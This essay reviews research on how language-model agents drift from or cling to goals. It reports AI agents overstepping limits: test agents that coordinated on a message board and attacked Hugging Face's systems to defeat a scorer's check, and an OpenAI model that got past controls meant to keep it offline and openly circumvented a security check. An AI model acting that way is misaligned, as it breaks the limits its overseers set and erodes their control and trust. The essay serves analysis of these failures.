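|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% |
| After pairs of answers | 38.2% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 800 | 22.4% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate rose and then fell below its starting level, but more than half of the rise came before reinforcement learning began. The further increase to 46.1% at step 200 amounts to six scenarios out of 76, and the checkpoints on either side scored only 34% and 38%, so the peak may be partly noise.

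The evidence for the later fall is stronger. Between the first checkpoint and the final model, the model stopped using instrumental reasoning in 13 scenarios and started using it in 3. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur only about 2% of the time. The rate also fell in a larger version of OLMo-3, from 35.5% to 22.4%, though that comparison covers only its first and final checkpoints.

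One explanation Alparslan and colleagues offer is that rewards for correct maths and code give a model little direct reason to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Training may then concentrate its answers on patterns that solve the problems. The benchmark measures only what models write about imagined situations, so Palisade's suggestion could still be right. A model could become less likely to write about avoiding shutdown while also becoming better at getting round an obstacle in a task.

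Another difficulty is that the decline in instrumental reasoning seems to depend on GPT-4o's scoring alone. GPT-4o, the main judge, found instrumental reasoning in 25% of answers at the first checkpoint and 11.84% of the final model's answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored the same answers as a check and agreed with GPT-4o on 75% and 88.16% of them, respectively. At each checkpoint, the two judges' agreement rate and the percentage of answers in which GPT-4o found instrumental reasoning add up to exactly 100%, as they would if Gemini had found none. The average difference between the judges' scores also equals GPT-4o's average score at both checkpoints, as it would if Gemini had scored every answer zero.

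The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words, which may have mattered. If the model learned to reason for longer during training, its later answers may have ended before it said what it would do.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), covers about 1,300 records of individual agents, including their reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents exchanged.

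The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. Some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test. Agents with these tasks began looking for a way to cheat, and some discovered in the process that they could communicate. About 1,200 agents eventually used a shared message board, and about 700 took part in the attack.

METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers, since they had already found a way to produce answers without solving the tasks. But the agents believed the scorer would also read their records and reject any answer they had obtained improperly. They were trying to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

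This resembles the blocked variant of *Instrumental Choices*, because the agents couldn't succeed by the official route and looked for another. In both cases, agents sometimes crossed limits they knew about. These agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, and most of the models that took shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices* had first opened a document setting out the limits.

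Other parts of the incident fit less well with a simple account of means and ends. Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of completing their task but might help the group. Many of the agents that others recruited for this had little budget left or believed they could no longer get a valid score, so they had little to lose. But METR also found a general inclination to help fellow agents. An agent that gives up its own run to help others isn't putting its survival first, and may not be putting its task first either.

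METR's investigators had only six days on site and relied on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to read most of the material. They didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

### Low rates and large incidents

The incident may seem to contradict the low laboratory rates partly because the figures count different things. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 700 attackers were at most a few percent of the total. But of 533 agents already active on the message board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack. Most of the others may never have faced the choice. In *Instrumental Choices*, the rate also depended on circumstances, though on a smaller scale, rising from 2% in the baseline to 18% when the official route was blocked.

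A low rate also gives little protection when there are many runs. If each run independently has a probability p of a serious violation, the probability of at least one in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a tendency appears in 0.1% of runs, the chance of seeing it at least once is about 10% in 100 runs, 63% in 1,000 and more than 99.99% in 10,000. A test with 168 runs per model would usually miss it.

The formula assumes that runs don't affect one another. This was true in *Instrumental Choices*, where a model that found a shortcut didn't help the other runs, but false at OpenAI, where one agent's discovery was available to hundreds of others on the message board. Joining an attack already under way may also have been easier than starting one. When agents can share discoveries, the number of violations depends heavily on whether any agent makes the first one.

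The agents in the incident also had far more time than those in *Instrumental Choices*, where a run ended after 160 messages or 30 minutes of work and the shortcut was already in the workspace. The incident lasted for days, during which agents could search for shortcuts that nobody had planned. A model that stops when it meets an obstacle in a short test might keep looking if it had a large budget and no accepted way to report that its task was impossible.

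So the two kinds of evidence are compatible, but that doesn't make the laboratory rates a good guide to what happens in such conditions. Both the models and the circumstances differed. The models at OpenAI included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that the company described as highly persistent, and METR couldn't run its own experiments on the unreleased one. We therefore can't tell from the incident how much was due to the impossible tasks and the message board, and how much to an unusually persistent model. Giving several models the same impossible tasks in a secure copy of the test, with and without a way to communicate, would help to separate these causes.

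## How language-model agents lose their task or cling to it

The agents that attacked Hugging Face kept working on a test that some of them could not pass. Other language-model agents drop tasks they could easily have continued. Both failures depend partly on how the agent stores its goal.

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. To turn it into an agent, developers write a program that keeps a record of the job. The record begins with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions and usually states the goal. The program adds users' messages, the model's replies and the results of its actions, and gives the model the whole record at every step. If the record gets too long, the program may cut or summarise it.

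Suppose a language model controls the post robot, and the first line of its record is an instruction to deliver a letter to the third floor. After forty steps, that instruction is one line among hundreds, including forty reports about corridors and lifts and three messages from staff who want the post room tidied. The robot has no internal need that grows while the letter waits, and it usually has no separate component that keeps delivery in control, as a planning agent's stored intention would. The model may represent its goal internally, but it derives that goal from the record and from tendencies it learned in training, so other text in the record can change which goal it pursues.

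### Measuring goal drift

*Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models by putting them in charge of a simulated investment portfolio. The system prompt told each agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. At each step, representing a quarter of a year, the agent got new money and a list of stocks. It also got news articles and emails that favoured the other goal, but none ordered it to change.

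The drift score compares an agent's behavior under this pressure with its behavior in a run without it. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into stocks that suit its goal without pressure, and 60% under pressure, its drift is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A separate score, drift through inaction, covers stocks the agent should have sold. If an agent meant to cut emissions ends with 30% of its portfolio in polluting companies under pressure, compared with 5% without it, its drift through inaction is 0.25.

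When the prompt only stated the goal, every agent drifted. Drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to minimise emissions. Some of this drift may have been reasonable, because the emails came from the fund's own stakeholders and employees, and a human manager might also have concluded from them that the fund's aims had changed. Drift fell significantly in every model when the prompt added that profit was the agent's "one and only goal" and that the agent should ignore emissions. The matching addition for emissions had the same effect.

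The stronger wording was not enough when the agent had to change goals partway through. In this version, the agent had to make money so that it could cut emissions later, then switch goals once the fund reached $5 billion. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters of making money. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks after the switch in all 240 runs, including some with 64 quarters of making money beforehand. All the agents were generally worse at selling old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

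The goal gets further away as the record grows, but this distance alone explains little of the drift. When Arike and colleagues replaced the money-making phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token (a word or part of a word), drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then kept the users' messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings. Drift rose with the number of these replies, which suggests that agents tend to continue whatever pattern of behaviour the record contains.

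This is weaker evidence than it may seem. An agent that copies random strings can't buy anything, so it gets the maximum score without pursuing a rival goal. Most correlations between this test and the original were also not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result only suggestive.

### Taking over a drifting agent's record

If agents continue the pattern in their record, a reliable agent might go wrong when it takes over from an unreliable one. Menon and colleagues tested this with newer models in the same simulation, between December 2025 and February 2026. Their measure looks at everything the agent holds at a given moment:

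drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (aligned − misaligned) / total

An agent with 70% of its money in stocks that suit its goal and 30% in stocks that don't has a drift of 0.3. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to zero if the agent goes back to holding only stocks that suit its goal.

Under pressure alone, every newer model stayed on its goal for 30 steps, apart from minor fluctuations. Only GPT-4o-mini, included for comparison, drifted. The researchers then gave the other models a record in which it had drifted and let them continue for ten steps. In further tests, the models took over from GPT-4o-mini ten steps after it should have switched from its instrumental goal of cutting emissions to making a profit.

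| Test in the stock-trading simulation | Models that consistently kept or regained the main goal |
|---|---|
| Pressure for 30 steps | All except GPT-4o-mini |
| Takeover after 30 steps of pressure | GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini |
| Takeover after a 16-step instrumental phase | GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning |
| Takeover after a 32-step instrumental phase | GPT-5.1 |

Models that had resisted 30 steps of pressure themselves drifted when they took over from the record of another agent that had already given way. Qwen3-235B and the version of Gemini 2.5 Flash without extended reasoning generally drifted further after taking over. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but didn't fully return to it. Results varied a lot between runs. The test of takeover after pressure used a single record from GPT-4o-mini, so another record might have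 produced a different ranking.

After the 32-step phase, most models bought the right stocks but kept the environmental ones they had inherited. In a run where it had carried out both phases itself, Qwen3-235B also called two of its low-emission stocks prime candidates for sale, but kept them because nobody had explicitly told it to sell. Its instructions did, however, cover money already invested.

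The longer phase may have produced higher drift scores partly because it left the new agent more stock to sell. Including GPT-4o-mini's extra ten steps, the new agent took over after 26 steps in one test and 42 in the other. Suppose every step brought the same budget, prices stayed level and GPT-4o-mini had bought only environmental stocks. An agent that then behaved identically in both tests, buying profitable stocks for ten steps and selling nothing, would end with a drift of 26/36, or 0.72, in the shorter test and 42/52, or 0.81, in the longer one.

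### When the goal itself changes

A record can also keep an agent pursuing a goal it no longer has. Menon and colleagues had each model maximise profit for 15 steps, then changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models reliably switched to the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning consistently kept pursuing profit, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually detected the change. In one run, it identified its earlier purchases as the opposite of what its instructions required.

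The same tendency could explain why the old goal was too stable in this test and why the assigned goal was not stable enough after a takeover. A model that gives a lot of weight to past actions will continue them whether they were right or wrong.

Whether a model obeys its system prompt in a direct conflict is a poor guide to whether it will drift, so training models to rank the system prompt above other text may not prevent drift. The researchers gave each agent a system prompt with one goal and a user message with the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, although it had drifted in several other tests. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had coped well with the edited system prompt. A direct order is easy to identify as a rival instruction, whereas drift can come from a long series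 of past actions, which is not an instruction.

The results also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent ordered the queue in a hospital emergency department. Its assigned goal was to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, and the competing pressure was to put the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of pairs of one insured and one uninsured patient in which the uninsured patient was ranked higher. Two insured and two uninsured patients make four pairs, so a queue with two pairs in the wrong order has a drift of 0.5.

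Most newer models stayed on this goal under pressure, but the Gemini model without reasoning and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning did not. Takeovers did less harm than in the stock-trading simulation. After a takeover under pressure, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably, and after a change of goals, only Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning failed to recover fully. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Patients also leave the queue, so there is less of the previous agent's work to undo.

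The drift score counts every departure from the assigned goal, even though priority stability allows a change for good reason. In the hospital test, an agent that moves a dying uninsured patient to the front gets a higher drift score, but many people would think it had a good reason.

### Dithering between lines of thought

Many models now write out long reasoning before they answer, and they can switch approaches partway through a problem, for example from algebra to geometry. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "underthinking" for abandoning a promising approach too early.

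In one of their examples, QwQ-32B-Preview began with an approach that would have worked, switched repeatedly until its solution contained 25 lines of thought, and finally guessed. The first approach took 411 of the 7,681 tokens. The underthinking score of a wrong answer is the share of the text that comes after the first promising approach, which here is

1 − 411/7681 ≈ 0.95

If none of the approaches was promising, the score is zero, because the model had nothing worth sticking to.

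On average, the models switched approaches 418% more often in wrong answers than in right ones. Hard problems could cause both the switching and the mistakes, so Wang and colleagues had other models judge whether each abandoned approach could have led to the right answer. More than 70% of the wrong answers contained at least one approach judged to be capable of this. However, the judges had the correct answer, which may have made some approaches look more promising than they were.

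Better evidence comes from making the models switch approaches less often. Wang and colleagues lowered the scores of words such as "alternatively" for the first 600 tokens of each new approach. In their basic formula, this divides the odds of choosing such a word by about 20. On 30 competition problems, the penalty raised QwQ's accuracy from 38.3% to 44.1%, but DeepSeek-R1's only from 73.8% to 74.8%. The penalty resembles the bonus that favors an animal's current activity over competing ones, except that the penalty ends after a fixed number of tokens.

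More persistence wasn't always better. With a much stronger penalty, extending it from 300 to 600 tokens lowered accuracy on the tuning problems from 39.4% to 38.0%. The penalty discourages leaving any approach, good or bad, so it can also keep a model on a hopeless one. *SmartSwitch* (2025) similarly attributes the harm to hasty switching rather than to switching itself.

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SteadyThought*, tried to reduce only the unnecessary switches. They found places where a model had changed direction, then made it continue the abandoned approach while blocking words that usually introduce a switch. If the model reached the right answer, they trained it to prefer that continuation to what it had originally written. On average, the four models used 19% to 35% fewer tokens, and their accuracy rose by about 2 to 4 percentage points. This training used only mathematics,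 but the models also improved at programming.

Two of these models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, are newer than those in the original study and still have the problem. They are much weaker than the best current models, so the results don't show how often the best models underthink. The training also used only cases in which persistence would have worked. The higher accuracy suggests that the models can still leave a bad approach, but problems where the obvious approach fails would test this more directly.

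### Interruptions partway through a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted six models during 165 tasks on websites. Each task began with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed. About 60% of the way through, the user added to the request, corrected it or withdrew a condition.

In one task, the agent had to compare the walking and driving times to a university. It had already entered a starting point on a map page when the user said the journey should begin at Randyland. In the failed run, the agent never properly replaced the old starting point, so its answer described the wrong journey. In the successful run, it corrected the starting point and recalculated the route. An agent can therefore read and accept a new instruction but leave in place something it did to follow the old one, much like the agents that kept their old stocks.

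When the user added a requirement partway through a task, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, and Mistral-Large-3 in 23%. Most successes came within the first ten of those actions. In the comparison runs, the models received only the original request. These runs show how much the update mattered, but not how often a model would have succeeded with the full request from the start, so some of the failures may have had nothing to do with the interruption.

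Interruptions rarely made agents fail tasks they could complete without them. In the tests with an added requirement, between one and five of the 165 tasks succeeded without the update but failed with it. Agents took about as many actions as they did without interruptions, though some wrote much more text. Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 1,700 extra tokens per task on average, compared with 138 for Claude Opus 4.5.

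Further updates generally improved results, because each supplied information the task required. Opus's success rate rose from 21% with one update to 42% with three. DeepSeek-V3.1's success rate fell after the third update, which Zou and colleagues interpret as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the drop was only one task out of 165.

Interruptions during reasoning can do more damage. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues found in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?* (2025) that models often became substantially less accurate when a problem changed while they were working on it. When told to hurry, some models immediately gave a wrong answer to a hard problem.

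All of these interruptions concerned the agent's current task, so they don't test whether an agent that leaves for a different job will come back to the first. The video-game guard didn't come back, because he forgot the burning warehouse. A language-model agent has an advantage over the guard because its record still contains the first job unless the program has removed it, but the agent may not act on that part of the record.

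### Running a business for months

Longer tests have agents run a simulated business, which in Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) is a single vending machine. Some runs went very well, but every model also had runs that failed. Typically, the agent misunderstood its situation, for example by believing that an order had already arrived, and then pursued something irrelevant or abandoned the business. These failures were not directly connected to the record filling up, which agrees with Arike and colleagues' finding that length alone explains little.

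Later simulations are longer or more complicated. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) describes Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year and includes suppliers who may act against the agent's interests. *MerchantBench* (2026) has agents run an online shop for 365 days.

In *AutoVend*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) gave five models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 20 vending machines to run for 180 days. Each agent started with 40,000 yuan and could choose from 1,372 products. New stock took three days to reach the warehouse and could expire. Visiting a machine cost 35 yuan a day however much the agent did there, so doing several jobs in one visit saved money. Four of the five agents earned less than a simple program that managed stock by fixed rules.

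Shi and colleagues trace the difficulties to choosing actions that were possible, managing stock and learning from experience, so those four did not necessarily lose their goal. An agent can pursue profit throughout and still buy too many sandwiches. The final balance is therefore a poor measure of priority stability unless someone also reads the record to see what the agent was trying to do.

Many goals, unlike making money, have an upper limit. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested language models on simple, long-running tasks in which they had to keep a quantity at a set level or balance several objectives. The models showed systematic failures that resemble runaway optimisation, in which an agent keeps pushing one quantity at the expense of everything else. This is a problem for the proposal to make agents safer by giving them bounded goals, because a reward formula with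 a target automatically penalises any excess, whereas a language model gets its target as text and may stop acting on it.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company built to work alone for very long periods. When the model met a restriction, it often kept trying, sometimes by looking for ways around it. Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

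In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to publish them on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions and, after about an hour, found a way past the controls that should have kept it offline. The result it published was a real improvement, and other contestants later used it.

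The model had two conflicting instructions in its record and acted on the wrong one. It then persisted with something that earlier models had given up on. Its task goal was very stable by the usual measures of drift, since it kept improving the small model and reported what it had found, but it broke a limit on how it could do the task.

Part of the explanation may be that an agent on a long job sees reminders of its task more often than of its limits. Every result concerns the task, while a limit may appear only once, near the beginning. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training them to remember kept them within their instructions for longer. But forgetting doesn't explain every case, since in another incident the model stated openly that it was getting around a security check.

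OpenAI paused access to the model and used the incidents to design new tests. It also added a monitor that looks at the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, because steps that look harmless individually can add up to something the user would not have approved. In replays of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks. OpenAI published no rates, and the replays could not reproduce the incidents exactly.

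### Reminders and written plans

Since the goal is text, an obvious remedy for drift is to write it more clearly or more often. Clearer wording helps in some situations. It reduced drift under pressure in all the models Arike and colleagues tested. Menon and colleagues added a line telling the agent to use its whole budget, including money it had already invested. With that line, GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal after a takeover, which it struggled to do otherwise. Most of the other models improved slightly or not at all.

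Instructions to persist seem to help less than a penalty on words that signal a switch between ideas. When Wang and colleagues told DeepSeek-R1 to complete every idea and not to give up halfway, its accuracy fell from 73.8% to 72.4%, while the penalty raised it slightly. The instruction made the model switch a little less often, and the penalty reduced switching much more.

Some indirect evidence suggests that repeating the goal would reduce drift. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued a record written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose reasoning contained more reminders of the main goal, than when it continued its own. The differences were usually not statistically significant, and the two records differed in other ways. A better test would insert the goal into the same record at every step and compare this with inserting an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

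A reminder also leaves the earlier actions in the record. If those actions are pulling the agent away from its goal, starting a new record with only the goal and the current state of the job might work better. Somebody would have to check the description of that state, because a drifting agent might describe its mistakes as progress.

Written plans can survive when the program shortens the record. In *AutoVend*, every agent could read and rewrite a notebook that the program kept in full. Four of the five still did worse than the fixed rules, so having somewhere to keep a plan is not enough. A plan can also preserve an assumption that is no longer true, such as the old starting point on the map. It would be more useful if it included the reason for each step and the conditions for dropping it. The post robot's plan might read "deliver the letter to the third floor unless the sender cancels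 it" and "charge first only if the battery is below 60".

### Where the comparison with animals fails

A language-model agent with a long record shows hysteresis, as a feeding dove does, but the causes and the benefits are different.

A dove that stays with its food avoids the walk to the water, but the stock-trading agents saved nothing by keeping their old stocks because, according to their instructions, the forecasts already allowed for trading fees.

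An animal's persistence also has natural limits. In Houston and Sumida's model, the feedback that favours eating levels off during a meal and fades once the animal stops, while thirst keeps growing until the animal switches to drinking. An agent's record of past actions doesn't fade but gets longer with every step, and a neglected goal gains no strength unless something in the record draws attention to it. The agent could therefore continue with the wrong goal indefinitely.

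Finally, a language-model agent, unlike a dove, can pick up a commitment from a record that somebody else wrote, as the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini did. For the same reason, while a dove stays thirsty until it drinks, an agent's developers can remove a commitment by editing the record, without waiting for the agent to satisfy it.
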